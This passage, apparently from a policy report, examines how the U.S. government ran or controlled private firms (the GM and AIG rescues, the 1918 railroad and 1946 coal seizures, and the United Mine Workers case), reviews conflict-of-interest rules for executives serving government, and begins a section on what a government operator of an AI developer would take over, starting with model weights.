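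The new directors wanted faster change than Henderson was making, and he resigned under pressure from them on December 1, less than five months after the sale. Whitacre took over, at first temporarily, and Akerson succeeded him in September 2010. In this case the directors, whom the Treasury had chosen, picked the chief executive themselves.

### The Treasury's rules for itself

The day before GM filed for bankruptcy, the Obama administration published four principles for managing its shares in private companies. They appear in the U.S. Treasury Department's *FACT SHEET* (2009):

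- The government would sell its shares as soon as practicable.
- It could set conditions before investing, including a restructuring and changes to the board.
- After that, it would manage its stake "in a hands-off, commercial manner". It would stay out of daily operations, and no government employee would serve on the board or work for the company.
- It would vote only on core matters such as the choice of directors and major transactions.

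The second principle let officials present almost any demand they made of GM before July 10 as a condition of the investment. For example, the same document announced that GM would build a new small car in an idle UAW factory, which would raise the share of its U.S. sales that it made at home.

The Congressional Oversight Panel doubted that the Treasury could change GM's culture while staying out of its management. It suggested doing what private equity firms often do: replace the managers, set a strategy and reporting rules, work closely with the company for the first few months, and then withdraw. It also recommended considering an independent trust to reduce political pressure. The Treasury came fairly close to following the private equity approach, but it did not put its GM shares in a trust.

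### Car dealerships

GM's February plan would have closed 1,650 of its 5,750 dealerships by 2014. The Auto Team called that slow pace an obstacle to GM's survival. In June, GM told 1,454 dealers that they would have to close by October 2010, about three times as many as it had planned to close by then. Bankruptcy let GM avoid state laws that protect dealers.

The team was following the example of Toyota, whose dealers each sold more than 1,000 new cars a year, while GM's sold fewer than 500. The team expected the remaining GM dealers to earn more with fewer competitors nearby, and to invest in better showrooms. Most of the experts it consulted agreed. But specialists at the Center for Automotive Research and J.D. Power told SIGTARP that the argument applied to cities and not to small towns, where GM faced little foreign competition. Almost half of the dealerships GM chose to close were in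 rural areas.

The Auto Team first estimated the job losses from dealership closures three weeks after rejecting GM's plan. In an internal memo, it estimated that GM's dealerships alone would lose about 43,000 jobs in the short term. SIGTARP concluded that the team had neither shown that such rapid closures were necessary nor properly weighed the harm to the economy.

SIGTARP also found that GM, not the team, chose which dealers would close. GM did not consistently follow its own criteria and often kept no record of why. SIGTARP criticized the Treasury for failing to monitor these choices. The Treasury had intervened heavily in the pace of the closures but did not check whether GM was treating dealers fairly, which was where they most needed oversight.

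The Treasury replied that it strongly disagreed with many of SIGTARP's conclusions, and that without government help GM and Chrysler would almost certainly have failed, eliminating hundreds of thousands of jobs. But SIGTARP had not disputed the need for a rescue. Bloom had told its auditors that the team could have left any one part of the restructuring alone, though he thought exempting the dealers would have conflicted with Obama's call for shared sacrifice.

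The House also wanted to force GM and Chrysler to take back the dealers they had dropped, but the final law, which Obama signed in December 2009, gave those dealers a right to binding arbitration instead (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Motor Vehicle Industry Restructuring and Dealership Terminations*, 2010). In March 2010 GM offered to restore 666 dealers, 450 of whom had lost only some of their GM brands. GM officials said restoring them would not harm the company. Their statement supports SIGTARP's view that GM could have survived if it had closed dealerships more slowly, although the economy had improved by then.

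### Delphi's pensions

Delphi, a parts maker, was part of GM until 1999. When the companies separated, three unions got GM to promise to cover any shortfall in their members' Delphi pensions, according to GAO. Salaried employees had no such promise. When Delphi's pension plans failed in 2009, the new GM honored the agreement with the UAW, but many salaried retirees lost part of their pensions.

The inspector general's 2013 audit found that the Treasury Auto Team's role at GM was meant to be advisory "but often was not", according to the Dayton Daily News' *Feds didn’t restore Delphi pensions because retirees had ‘no leverage’*. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Oversight of the SIGTARP Report on Treasury's Role* (2013) records a hearing that September at which Republicans cited the audit's finding that the team had actively negotiated the overall deal with the UAW.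 Democrats answered that a GM official had decided against helping Delphi's salaried retirees, partly because their pensions had been fully funded when Delphi left GM, while the union members' pensions had not.

According to CNNMoney (2013), Treasury official Timothy Massad said there were "sound commercial reasons" for the payments and that some officials thought the auditors had misquoted them or taken their words out of context. The commercial argument is strong, because GM needed the UAW's consent to leave bankruptcy quickly and a strike could have ruined the plan. But the UAW was also an important political ally of the administration. Helping it served both commercial and political purposes, so the outcome cannot show which mattered more.

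### Pay and foreign governments

The Treasury stayed involved in executive pay throughout. Kenneth Feinberg, who set the pay of AIG's top executives, did the same at GM. Akerson complained publicly that the limits made it harder to recruit. But Congress had required limits on pay at bailed-out companies, so the Treasury could not have left pay entirely to GM's board.

The directors had more freedom over Opel, GM's German subsidiary. GM had agreed to sell a majority stake in Opel to a group led by the parts maker Magna, and the German government was pressing Washington over the sale. In November 2009 the board decided to keep Opel, which angered the German government. The board's decision is some of the best evidence that the Treasury let it make a major business decision.

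The Treasury became more active again when it prepared to sell its GM shares. It helped decide which foreign investors GM could approach, according to The Truth About Cars' *The Invisible Hand Of The United States Treasury* (2010). The Treasury also owned 12 percent of the common stock of Citigroup, one of the banks handling the sale. A large shareholder would normally want a say in such a sale, but few have to consider foreign policy or own part of a bank handling it.

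### Profits and the loss to taxpayers

GM made $865 million in the first quarter of 2010 and $4.7 billion for common shareholders over the whole year, its first annual profit since 2004. In November 2010 it sold shares to the public at $33 each. The Treasury raised about $13.5 billion in that offering and cut its stake to about a third. It still held more than a quarter of GM in September 2012, when the Los Angeles Times (2012) urged it to sell even though waiting might reduce the loss.

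The Treasury sold its last General Motors shares in December 2013. It had recovered about $39 billion of the $49.5 billion it invested, a loss of roughly $10.5 billion. The inspector general later put the loss at $11.2 billion, because the Treasury had also written off a claim against the old company. These figures leave out the taxes and jobs that the rescue preserved.

### How much the new managers contributed

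Most of GM's quick return to profit probably came from the bankruptcy and the government's money. The U.S. Treasury Department estimated that the old GM could break even only if Americans bought more than 16 million vehicles a year from all carmakers combined. After the restructuring, it needed only 10 million. Americans bought about 11.6 million in 2010, enough for the new GM to make money but far too few for the old one. Lower debts, union concessions and plant closures account for much of the drop in the break-even point.

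GM also had little time to benefit from its new leaders before it returned to profit. Its first profitable quarter began a month after Henderson left, and a new car takes years to develop. Henderson had been Wagoner's deputy, and the plan he took into bankruptcy mostly extended and sped up cuts that Wagoner had proposed. The Auto Team's insistence on deeper cuts may have mattered more than the change of chief executive.

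Rattner disagreed, saying, "The jockey is as important as the horse." He has a good case about the board, since the old directors had supported Wagoner through years of losses, while the new ones were willing to remove a chief executive within months. Replacing Wagoner also had a political purpose because, according to WardsAuto, the task force felt it could not justify giving billions more to a chief executive with his record. His departure may therefore have helped GM get the money that saved it.

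## Whether the staff become federal employees

AIG and GM staff remained employees of private companies throughout the rescues. The government had power over the companies as a shareholder and lender, which did not make it the employer of their staff. AIG therefore remained bound by its retention contracts, and the limits on executive pay came from the bailout rules rather than federal employment law.

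Seizures are harder to classify because a government agency takes over the operation of the business. Judges and officials have classified the same workers differently for different purposes. In late 1946, a coal miner was treated as a government employee if his union called a strike. But under the government's own regulations, his company still owed the taxes, and claimants could still sue it.

### The order against the 1946 coal strike

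The Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932 barred federal courts, with few exceptions, from issuing injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it) in labor disputes. Until then, judges had often broken strikes with temporary injunctions, long before any court decided whether the strikes were legal.

The government asked for such an order on November 18, 1946, two days before Lewis's coal strike was due. Krug's agreement with the union applied "for the period of Government possession", so the government argued that Lewis could not end it early. Lewis relied on a clause in the 1945 contract that let either side end the agreement after giving notice. Without first hearing from the union, the judge ordered Lewis to withdraw his notice. He later found Lewis and the union in contempt for ignoring the order.

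In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the judge could issue that order. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, who wrote the main opinion, conceded that the Norris-LaGuardia Act would probably have forbidden the order if a private employer had asked for it. He therefore had to show that the act did not cover the government's disputes with its own employees, and that the miners were government employees.

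On the first point, Vinson relied on an old rule that a general law does not take away the government's rights unless Congress clearly says so. The act did not mention the government. Its sponsor in the House, Fiorello LaGuardia, had told colleagues in 1932 that he did not see how it could apply to the United States.

Vinson argued that the miners were government employees because the government controlled the mines. He wrote that Congress had meant a seized mine to become a government facility for purposes of production, as completely as if the government owned it. Krug had negotiated the miners' contract without the owners, on matters that employers normally settle with a union. Lewis had also weakened his own argument in a letter of November 15, in which he called the owners "strangers" to the agreement and described the miners as "400,000 men who now serve the Government of the United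 States".

Vinson limited this conclusion to "the purposes of this case". He did not say that the miners were federal employees in general.

### The regulations that Vinson had to explain away

The Coal Mines Administration's own regulations gave the union its best evidence. They provided that:

- the companies' managers would stay, with much the same functions as before;
- none of the mines' earnings or liabilities would be for the government's account;
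- the companies would remain liable for federal, state and local taxes, and people could still sue them;
- nothing in the regulations made mine personnel "officers and employees of the Federal Government" under the federal employment statutes.

Vinson answered the point about managers by noting that the Coal Mines Administrator could remove them, so the government had kept ultimate control. He did not decide whether the rules on earnings, taxes and lawsuits were valid, writing only that they had "little persuasive weight" on the relationship between the government and the miners. The section containing the last provision also declared that everyone at the mines was "called upon" to serve the government.

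The reply about earnings is weak, because who keeps the profits and pays the debts is normally good evidence of who is running a business. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas, whose votes Vinson needed, thought this was essential. They agreed that the miners were government employees only because they concluded that the government was legally operating the mines for its own account, whatever the regulations implied. They wrote that if the government were merely pretending to operate the mines, it would be obtaining an injunction for the benefit of private employers, which the act prohibited.

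Justice Stanley Reed joined Vinson's opinion, and four years later he cast the deciding vote in the Pewee Coal case. Together, the decisions let the government treat miners as its employees during a strike while leaving most of the mine's losses with the company.

### Four justices against the injunction

Justices Felix Frankfurter, Robert Jackson, Frank Murphy and Wiley Rutledge thought the Norris-LaGuardia Act barred the order. Frankfurter called the miners' relationship to the government "hybrid". They were neither ordinary company employees nor like clerks at the Treasury, whose pay and hours no union had ever negotiated. He recalled that Under Secretary of War Patterson had compared the government to a receiver, a person a court appoints to keep a troubled business going. Courts could not forbid strikes at railroads in receivership, so Frankfurter saw no reason why they could forbid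 them at seized mines.

His strongest evidence came from Congress. In 1943 Senator Tom Connally, who sponsored the War Labor Disputes Act, proposed letting the attorney general seek injunctions against violations of the act, such as organizing a strike at a seized plant. The Senate voted the proposal down. The Truman administration requested the same power in a bill during the railroad strike of May 1946, but the bill never became law.

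Vinson replied that senators speaking in 1943 could not tell the Court what Congress had meant in 1932, and that the House had never considered the question. Frankfurter's account is more convincing, because Connally is unlikely to have fought for a power he thought the government already had.

Murphy worried that, under the ruling, a later president could seize a business at its owners' request, get an injunction on the theory that the workers were now federal employees, and return the business once the strike was over. He thought this was essentially what had happened at the mines. Krug had weakened the government's claim to be the employer by telling the union to take its new demands to the owners.

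### Why the fines survived

Frankfurter and Jackson still voted to uphold the convictions for criminal contempt, which punishes past disobedience. They agreed with Vinson that when there is real doubt about a judge's power to issue an order, people must obey it until a court sets it aside. Lewis could therefore be punished even if he was right about the Norris-LaGuardia Act.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld $700,000 of the trial judge's fine against the union as punishment for what it had already done. The union would owe the remaining $2.8 million only if it failed to withdraw Lewis's notice fully within five days of the Court's formal order. Justices Black and Douglas would have made all the fines depend on future obedience.

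Under the War Labor Disputes Act, the maximum penalty for organizing a strike at a seized mine was a $5,000 fine and a year in prison. The government obtained a $700,000 fine without a jury trial by treating the miners as its employees.

Brinley argues that the union's failed attempt to keep private-sector rights in the seized mines revived the labor injunction and led to the limits on unions in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. He is right about the injunction, but Taft-Hartley had other causes. By his own figures, nearly 1.7 million workers were on strike in January 1946, four months before Krug took the mines. Taft-Hartley also made the workers' status less important in later strikes, because it lets the government seek an injunction of up to 80 days in a national emergency without seizing anything.

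### Payroll and appropriations

From 1918 to 1920, federal money paid railroad workers' wages. The Federal Control Act made each railroad's operating receipts the property of the United States and let the Railroad Administration spend them without an appropriation from Congress. Each railroad had a federal treasurer, whose bank account carried the railroad's name and the words "Federal Account". Without a law like the Federal Control Act, an agency that put a seized company's workers on its own payroll would need an appropriation that covered them.

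Who paid the staff also affected what an agency could order. At S. A. Woods in 1942, War Department officials doubted that the Army could lawfully apply a union-membership rule to people on a federal payroll. No court ruled on the question, which stopped mattering once a private company took over the plant.

### Civil service rules, taxes and benefits

McAdoo told railroad workers that they were now "the direct servants of the public", but he did not make them ordinary civil servants. He set their pay through his own wage orders. In September 1918 the Director General of Railroads (1918) listed a uniform compensation, insurance and pension plan for employees as still "under consideration", which suggests he had not moved them into an existing federal plan.

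Truman worded his 1950 railroad order more narrowly, limiting the government's possession to property and other assets used to run the lines, according to the Truman Library's text. The Army still threatened to dismiss workers in February 1951. An agency evidently did not need to claim the workers as civil servants to discipline them.

The coal regulations left the companies' tax treatment much as it had been before the seizure. The companies were liable for all federal taxes, a liability that would, on its face, include the employer's share of Social Security tax. Krug's agreement also directed the operating managers to give miners the protection of workers' compensation and occupational disease laws. Social Security did not exist when the government ran the railroads in 1918. Under the Federal Control Act, the railroad companies bore the wartime income and profits taxes, and most other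 taxes were paid from operating revenue.

### McAdoo's ban on political activity

On August 31, 1918, shortly before the fall elections, McAdoo restricted the political activity of everyone working on the railroads. In General Order No. 42, he wrote that many people believed private railroads had gained political influence by spending money on campaigns and coercing their employees. He argued that under government control, railroad workers had no reason to engage in politics and a duty to stay out of it.

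No officer, attorney or employee could:

- hold a post in a political organization that solicited funds;
- serve as a delegate to a political convention, or as its chairman or an officer;
- solicit or receive political contributions, or give to a fund collected by a railroad or government employee;
- manage a political campaign;
- run for political office, apart from local school and park boards;
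- try to coerce another employee's vote, on pain of immediate dismissal.

Anyone who wanted to run for office or manage a campaign had to resign first. Two weeks later McAdoo let people already in elected office finish their terms, and before the end of the year he replaced the order with a modified version.

McAdoo thus imposed restrictions much like those on civil servants without settling whether railroad workers were civil servants. He could do so because he controlled their jobs.

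### Union contracts with two employers

Krug's contract made the government the miners' employer for bargaining, but the companies remained subject to labor law. Jones & Laughlin's dispute with its foremen showed that the same employees could make claims on both the government and the company. This was useful to the union because an agreement with the government would expire when the seizure ended.

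### Whom an injured or unpaid worker could sue

The leading case on liability is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Missouri Pacific Railroad Co. v. Ault* (1921). It concerned unpaid wages, but its reasoning also applies to injuries. Ault, a railroad worker in Arkansas, earned $2.50 a day. He lost his job on July 29, 1918, while the government was running the line, and was owed $50. Under Arkansas law, a railroad that did not pay a dismissed worker within seven days also owed him a penalty equal to his daily wage for each day until it paid. The state courts ordered both the company and the Director General to pay the $50 and a $390 penalty.

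Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the company owed nothing, because the government had completely separated it from the management of its railroad and the Railroad Administration directed the workers. The Director General had to pay the wages, because Congress had allowed people to sue the government over its operation of the railroads. But Congress had agreed only to compensate people, and the $390 was a state penalty, so Ault could not collect it from the United States.

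McAdoo had already issued General Order No. 50, which required people to bring claims for deaths, injuries, damaged property and broken contracts against him rather than the companies. Brandeis held that McAdoo had the authority to issue it. In an earlier order, McAdoo had also written that fining the government for breaking railroad laws would be futile. He would instead punish the people responsible for willful violations, so staff could be disciplined for violations that their companies would previously have been fined for.

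The coal regulations took the opposite approach and left the companies open to lawsuits. That fits Brandeis's reasoning fairly well, since the coal companies' presidents were still running the mines. But Vinson declined to rule on those regulations in 1947, so it is uncertain whether an agency can leave a company liable for work the agency controls.

### The answers side by side

| Purpose | Case | Were the staff federal employees? |
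|---|---|---|
| Stopping a strike | Coal mines, 1946–1947 | Yes, for the purposes of that case |
| Payroll | Railroads, 1918–1920 | In effect: wages came from receipts that belonged to the government |
| Union-membership rules | S. A. Woods, 1942 | Possibly; officials had doubts, but no court ruled |
| Civil service laws | Coal mines, 1946–1947 | No, under the regulations |
| Taxes | Coal mines, 1946–1947 | The companies remained liable under the regulations |
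| Political activity | Railroads, 1918 | McAdoo restricted them much as if they were |
| Union contracts | Coal mines, 1946–1947 | The government signed the contract, but the companies were still employers |
| Claims for wages and injuries | Railroads, 1918–1920 | The government was liable, and the companies were not |
| All purposes | AIG and GM | No |

### Whether employees may simply quit

No court in these cases decided whether the government could make an individual employee stay, but officials assumed that people could leave. In his first order, McAdoo asked only that employees who wanted to leave give the usual notice. The War Labor Disputes Act punished people who organized strikes at seized plants, but it expressly protected anyone who had merely stopped working.

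The 1946 order applied to Lewis, the union and people acting with them. The union argued in the trial court that the order violated, among other provisions, the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans involuntary servitude. Vinson's opinion does not discuss that argument. The case also did not test what would happen if hundreds of people resigned separately, without a union or a common plan. An AI developer's researchers could leave that way, and the Army's 1951 threat of dismissal and loss of seniority would mean little to someone with another job offer.

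### Ethics, secrecy and pay

The precedents also leave open which rules would bind the staff who stayed. Federal civil service law generally defines an employee as someone who is appointed by a federal official, performs a federal function and works under a federal official's supervision. Staff at a seized company might meet the last two conditions without being appointed. Federal ethics rules on outside income and shareholdings might then not apply to them automatically, and the agency would have to write its own, as McAdoo did for political activity.

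Secrecy is harder to enforce, because an agency can dismiss people for breaking its rules only while they are still on staff. None of these rulings decided whether a seizing agency could enforce the company's confidentiality agreements or require new ones.

McAdoo paid his regional directors high salaries, which shows that federal service did not have to mean ordinary government pay. But he paid them from railroad receipts under a law Congress had written for the purpose. An agency without such a law might have to leave staff on the company's payroll to keep paying them at its rates.

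## Conflicts of interest when private executives run a business for the government

Company presidents who ran seized mines and mills for the government usually kept their company pay and shares, and expected to run the business for its owners again. This gave them several conflicts of interest, and a rule that addresses one often doesn't address the others.

An executive working for the government can favor his own company. In 1954 Adolphe Wenzell, a vice president of the investment bank First Boston, was an unpaid adviser to the Bureau of the Budget on what it should cost to finance a private power plant in Arkansas. First Boston then arranged the financing.

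An executive can also influence the terms on which his company gets paid or gets its property back. In 1952 the steel presidents ran the mills for Sawyer while their companies sued him to recover them.

An executive can delay a policy he dislikes. In early 1942 Robert Guthrie resigned from the War Production Board, complaining that executives there were slowing the conversion of civilian factories to war work. Time's *The Pain and the Necessity* compared this to a remark in the London Economist that someone who has spent his life in a trade will see "the pain more clearly than the necessity". This conflict is hard to police because deliberate delay can look like honest caution, and because a delay can help a whole industry without anyone making a decision about a particular company.

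Finally, an executive can use what he learned in the job after he leaves. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to a Pentagon plan to staff a new contracting office with people from finance, technology and defense companies, who would be paid up to $438,000 a year. She saw no protections to stop them from exploiting their access to privileged information (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). She was warning of a risk, since the program was new.

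### From dollar-a-year men to the 1962 statute

Federal law already prohibited some conflicts of interest in 1917. An 1863 law made it a crime for anyone with an interest in a company's profits to act as the government's agent in dealing with that company. In March 1917 Congress also barred officials from taking private pay for their government work. But the war agencies needed people who understood industries such as copper and steel, and few executives would move to Washington for a government salary. Many instead served as *dollar-a-year men*, who worked for nominal or no pay, often while still on a company's payroll. Agencies paid the dollar because the law generally stopped them from accepting free work.

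Roosevelt's defense agencies revived the use of dollar-a-year men before the United States entered the Second World War. In a February 1941 speech described by the U.S. Senate Historical Office, Senator Harry Truman warned against awarding defense contracts in a way that made "the big men bigger". He went on to lead a Senate committee that investigated the defense program, and in January 1942 it criticized the practice. The committee worried less about outright corruption than about executives who naturally saw problems the way their industries did, and it wanted the government to hire people on salary instead. Donald Nelson, head of the War Production Board, answered that he could not get the specialists he needed on government pay. The committee still disliked the arrangement but did not force him to end it during the war.

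The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Truman signed as president, wrote the practice into law. It lets the president employ people "of outstanding experience and ability without compensation", and that wording is still in the current code on GovInfo. The act also allowed exemptions from older conflict-of-interest laws. An executive working without government pay could keep his company salary, but he could not negotiate government contracts with his employer.

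In 1955 and 1956 a House antitrust subcommittee under Emanuel Celler held hearings on these appointments. It found that unpaid executives headed Commerce Department divisions that dealt with their own industries. They were barred from negotiating with their employers, but a division head could still help his company through general policy. In 1955 Congress tightened the terms by requiring an agency to certify that it could not find a qualified person on salary and to publish the name of the executive's company.

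Wenzell's case reached the U.S. Supreme Court in 1961. By then the government had canceled the power plant, and the plant's sponsors wanted compensation. The Court ruled that they could not enforce the contract, because Wenzell had advised the government while his bank stood to gain. The government did not have to prove that he had acted corruptly or that it had lost money.

Congress replaced the old statutes the next year. 18 U.S.C. 208 makes it a crime for federal officials to take part personally and substantially in a "particular matter" that they know will affect their own financial interests. The law also counts the interests of a spouse, minor child, business partner, outside employer and anyone with whom the official has arranged a future job. A particular matter can concern one company or a distinct group, such as an industry, but the rule does not cover broad policy that affects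 many different groups.

The 1962 law also created the *special government employee*, whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days a year. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) notes that a private company may pay these employees for the time they spend on government work, which it may not do for regular employees. Section 208 still applies to special government employees.

The same law ended the Defense Production Act's exemptions for people in the executive branch. In 2009, according to amendment notes on CustomsMobile, Congress deleted a clause requiring agencies to avoid conflicts of interest as far as possible when they appointed unpaid executives. The deletion matters less than it seems to because, without the exemptions, those appointees still have to obey section 208.

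Section 208 would be awkward to apply to an operating manager like those in the coal mines. If he counted as a federal employee, he would need a waiver to make almost any decision about his own company legally. If he did not count as a federal employee, section 208 would not restrict him at all.

### What each remedy leaves unsolved

McAdoo required executives who ran the railroads for the government to give up their company posts. An executive who does this no longer answers to both the company and the government, but he can still own company shares and hope to return to his old job.

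Selling shares is a stronger safeguard. In 1953 the Senate would not confirm Charles Wilson, the president of General Motors, as Secretary of Defense until he agreed to sell about $2.5 million of GM stock. He sold it and served for more than four years. A sale is harder when the shares have no public market, and it does not address decisions the official has already made.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, is a recent example. He promised in an ethics agreement published by the Office of Government Ethics (2025) to stay out of matters affecting his finances unless he got a waiver. IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* reported that he held shares in Elon Musk's AI company xAI when the Pentagon announced two deals with it, in July and December 2025. Four days before the second announcement, the ethics office issued him a certificate for selling the shares,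 and he later sold them for $24 million. Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic’s Rival* (2026) reported that he was central to the Pentagon's decision to blacklist Anthropic while holding a multimillion-dollar stake in a competitor. These dates do not prove that he acted for his own benefit, but they show why officials should sell their shares in an industry before they start making decisions about it.

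Recusal works for an adviser with a few conflicts of interest, but an executive running a whole company cannot recuse himself from its main business. If he hands over every decision that affects his former employer, he may be giving up the work the government hired him to do.

Disclosure lets other people watch for favoritism, but the official still has the same interests, as Crowley did with his outside pay.

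A waiver lets an appointee work on a matter despite having a financial interest in it. The usual test under section 208 is whether the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of the appointee's work. The official who made the appointment decides, and may badly want to keep the appointee.

The last remedy is supervision by someone with no stake. AIG's trust agreement required this of the trustees who voted the government's shares. Such a requirement is harder to impose at the top of the government, because section 208 does not cover the president. CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock as he pressed chip giant* (2026) reported in November that President Trump held tens of millions of dollars in Nvidia shares while pressing the chipmaker to reinstate Jensen Huang. Section 208 does cover Cabinet members, but they can still have large holdings in the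 industries they oversee. Raw Story's *Trump official who wants data centers on public lands* (2026) reported that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, who leads the White House effort to build AI infrastructure, had tens of millions of dollars in AI.

### Edward Liddy's Goldman Sachs shares

AIG's staff remained private employees, so section 208 did not apply to its chief executive, Edward Liddy. When he took the job in September 2008, he was a director of Goldman Sachs and chairman of its audit committee. He left Goldman's board on September 23 (Goldman Sachs 2008), a week after the Federal Reserve authorized AIG's rescue loan, but he kept his Goldman shares.

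In April 2009 the Washington Examiner's *AIG head's $3M in Goldman stock raises apparent conflict of interest* reported that Liddy's stake in Goldman was worth more than $3 million. Goldman was the largest recipient of the money AIG had paid to other financial firms during the rescue, receiving $12.9 billion according to PropertyCasualty360 (2009). Representative Elijah Cummings again called on Liddy to resign, arguing that even the appearance of a conflict was alarming.

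AIG's spokeswoman said that Liddy had owned Goldman shares before he joined Goldman's board, had taken his pay as a director in restricted stock and had never sold any Goldman shares (Insurance Journal, 2009). She also said he had played no part in AIG's discussions with Goldman and the other firms AIG owed. Salon's *AIG CEO Ed Liddy's not-so-secret Goldman ties* (2009) agreed that he had a conflict but pointed out that nobody had hidden it, because Goldman had listed his holdings in a proxy statement, which companies send to shareholders before a vote.

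The reply about the discussions is plausible, because the New York Fed led the main negotiations with those firms in November 2008. The Examiner itself saw no reason to think that Liddy had influenced AIG to favor Goldman. Goldman's shares were worth roughly $60 billion in total at the time, so Liddy owned about 0.005 percent of the company. If Goldman had lost the whole $12.9 billion, his proportional share would have been about $650,000. But if AIG's collapse had brought Goldman down as well, he could have lost his entire stake. Either loss would have been far more than the $1 a year that AIG paid him.

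Selling the shares would not have removed any conflict arising from what Liddy may have learned as a Goldman director. He testified at a hearing in May 2009 that he might have been privy to discussions relevant to AIG's finances in that role, according to Insurance Journal's *AIG Leaders Grilled on Bailout Repay at Congressional Hearing* (2009).

CEI's *AIG CEO Liddy owns millions in stock in bailout beneficiary Goldman* made the best criticism of the arrangement: Liddy answered neither to private shareholders nor to government ethics rules. AIG did have private shareholders, but they could not outvote the government. The trustees had to meet conflict-of-interest rules, but the government had not required Liddy to sell his stake in Goldman, which AIG owed billions. The Treasury could have made selling it a condition of the job. Some of his stock stayed restricted until May 2009, but AIG could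 have barred him in writing from decisions about Goldman until then.

### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new Reserve unit, Detachment 201. Stan (2026), in *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow*, lists them with the positions they have held:

- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir
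- Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta
- Kevin Weil, former chief product officer of OpenAI
- Bob McGrew, adviser to Thinking Machines Lab

Three more tech executives joined on June 10, 2026: Dane Knecht of Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the venture capital firm Sutter Hill and Serkan Piantino, formerly of Reddit. According to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026), they signed eight-year contracts and must serve at least 112 hours a year. That month the Army had not yet given the new officers any projects, because it was still reviewing their financial disclosures. The Navy was recruiting for a similar program.

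Members of the detachment advise the Army part-time, so they have less of a conflict of interest than the railroad presidents whom the Army made colonels in 1950 and left in charge of their own railroads. Still, several members' companies sell to the military. Briefly's *Tech execs from companies chasing defense contracts are now Army officers* reports that a watchdog group, the Democracy Defenders Fund, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate the first four commissions because it feared that the officers could influence contracts or pass inside information to their companies.

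An Army spokesman told DefenseScoop that officers in Detachment 201 must stay out of anything that affects their financial interests (*Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201*, 2026). The officers file confidential disclosure forms and may not take part in choosing vendors, and lawyers review each of their tasks. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said that Sankar could not deal with "any program AI" as a reservist but had helped manage talent.

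These rules are stricter than those for the railroad colonels, but outsiders cannot easily check them. The Army says the first group influenced work on industrial investment, autonomous systems and counter-drone technology, all of which could matter to technology companies, but it gave few details. Recusal also limits how much the Army can use the executives' expertise. It recruited Miller, a leading expert on military software, and then had to keep him away from some of the work he knows best.

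A wartime case suggests some caution about judging officers by their backgrounds. Lewis Strauss, a former partner in an investment bank, was working for the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance when a House committee investigated him for a possible conflict of interest. In an oral history at the Truman Library, a former member of the Truman Committee's staff called the inquiry a "fishing expedition".

### Waivers for David Sacks

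David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency as a special government employee from early 2025. He sold some of his investments and received waivers for others. The first waiver, dated March 5, 2025, and quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*, let him work on matters affecting the digital asset industry in general. According to Axios (2025), a White House memo about his AI holdings, posted that June, indicated that he was selling his stakes in companies such as xAI and Meta.

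*Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (The Public's Radio, December 2025) reported that Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI. That count overstates his personal interest, because it includes the firm's holdings and many technology companies now use AI in some way. But it suggests how many companies his advice could affect.

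Kathleen Clark, a specialist in government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, told NPR (2025) that Sacks's waiver was "like a presidential pardon in advance". Sacks replied on his podcast that he had divested hundreds of millions of dollars. These points are compatible, since he gave up a great deal and the White House decided for itself that what remained was acceptable. Outsiders could not properly check that decision because his financial disclosure was not public, a complaint made in a letter to the ethics office on the Senate Banking Committee website. Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury proposed a bill that would make such disclosures public and require the ethics office to agree to waivers like his.

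Sacks left the post in March 2026, telling Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee had run out, according to Reuters. Warren had argued the previous September that he was probably past the 130-day limit. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, notes that he had not worked those days consecutively. Sacks became co-chair of the president's science and technology council, whose members include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI, so leaving the post had not ended his influence.

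### Whether insiders need to keep their stake

Defenders of these arrangements usually argue that only insiders know how to run the business, and there is good evidence for part of this. The Army depended on Montgomery Ward's own supervisors, and production at Air Associates improved only when the old managers returned.

An executive can know a business without keeping a financial interest in it. McAdoo's federal managers were mostly experienced railroad officers who had given up their company posts. General Aniline kept up its war production after losing many of its leaders. Wilson kept his knowledge of manufacturing when he sold his GM stock. None of these cases proves that separating managers from private interests improved results, but they are strong evidence that it was workable.

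Nelson's objection about pay is harder to answer. An executive who gives up a salary and unvested shares may lose a fortune, and not everyone will accept that loss out of patriotism. The high salaries McAdoo paid partly solved the problem, but the government would now need the money and probably a new law to do the same.

Separation is also easier to require of a few leaders than of a whole technical staff like the one at AIG Financial Products. Strict rules are most justified for the people who set policy, choose suppliers or negotiate what the owners will receive. An engineer who makes none of those decisions can do much less damage by keeping some shares.

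## What a government operator of an AI developer would take over

Most of an AI developer's value in late 2026 lies in files, people and contracts to use other companies' computers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-documented example because it had to disclose its finances and ownership before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Officials running such a company would also have to supervise its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human help. Agents now do much of the leading developers' coding and a growing share of their research.

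### Model weights

Customers pay to use a trained model, which consists of its *model weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. An employee or an intruder could copy the weights before a seizure and leave the original untouched, which nobody could have done with the Pewee mine in Tennessee before Ickes took it. An agency might then take possession of everything on its list without knowing that someone else had the same model, and dismissing the person who made the copy would not get it back.

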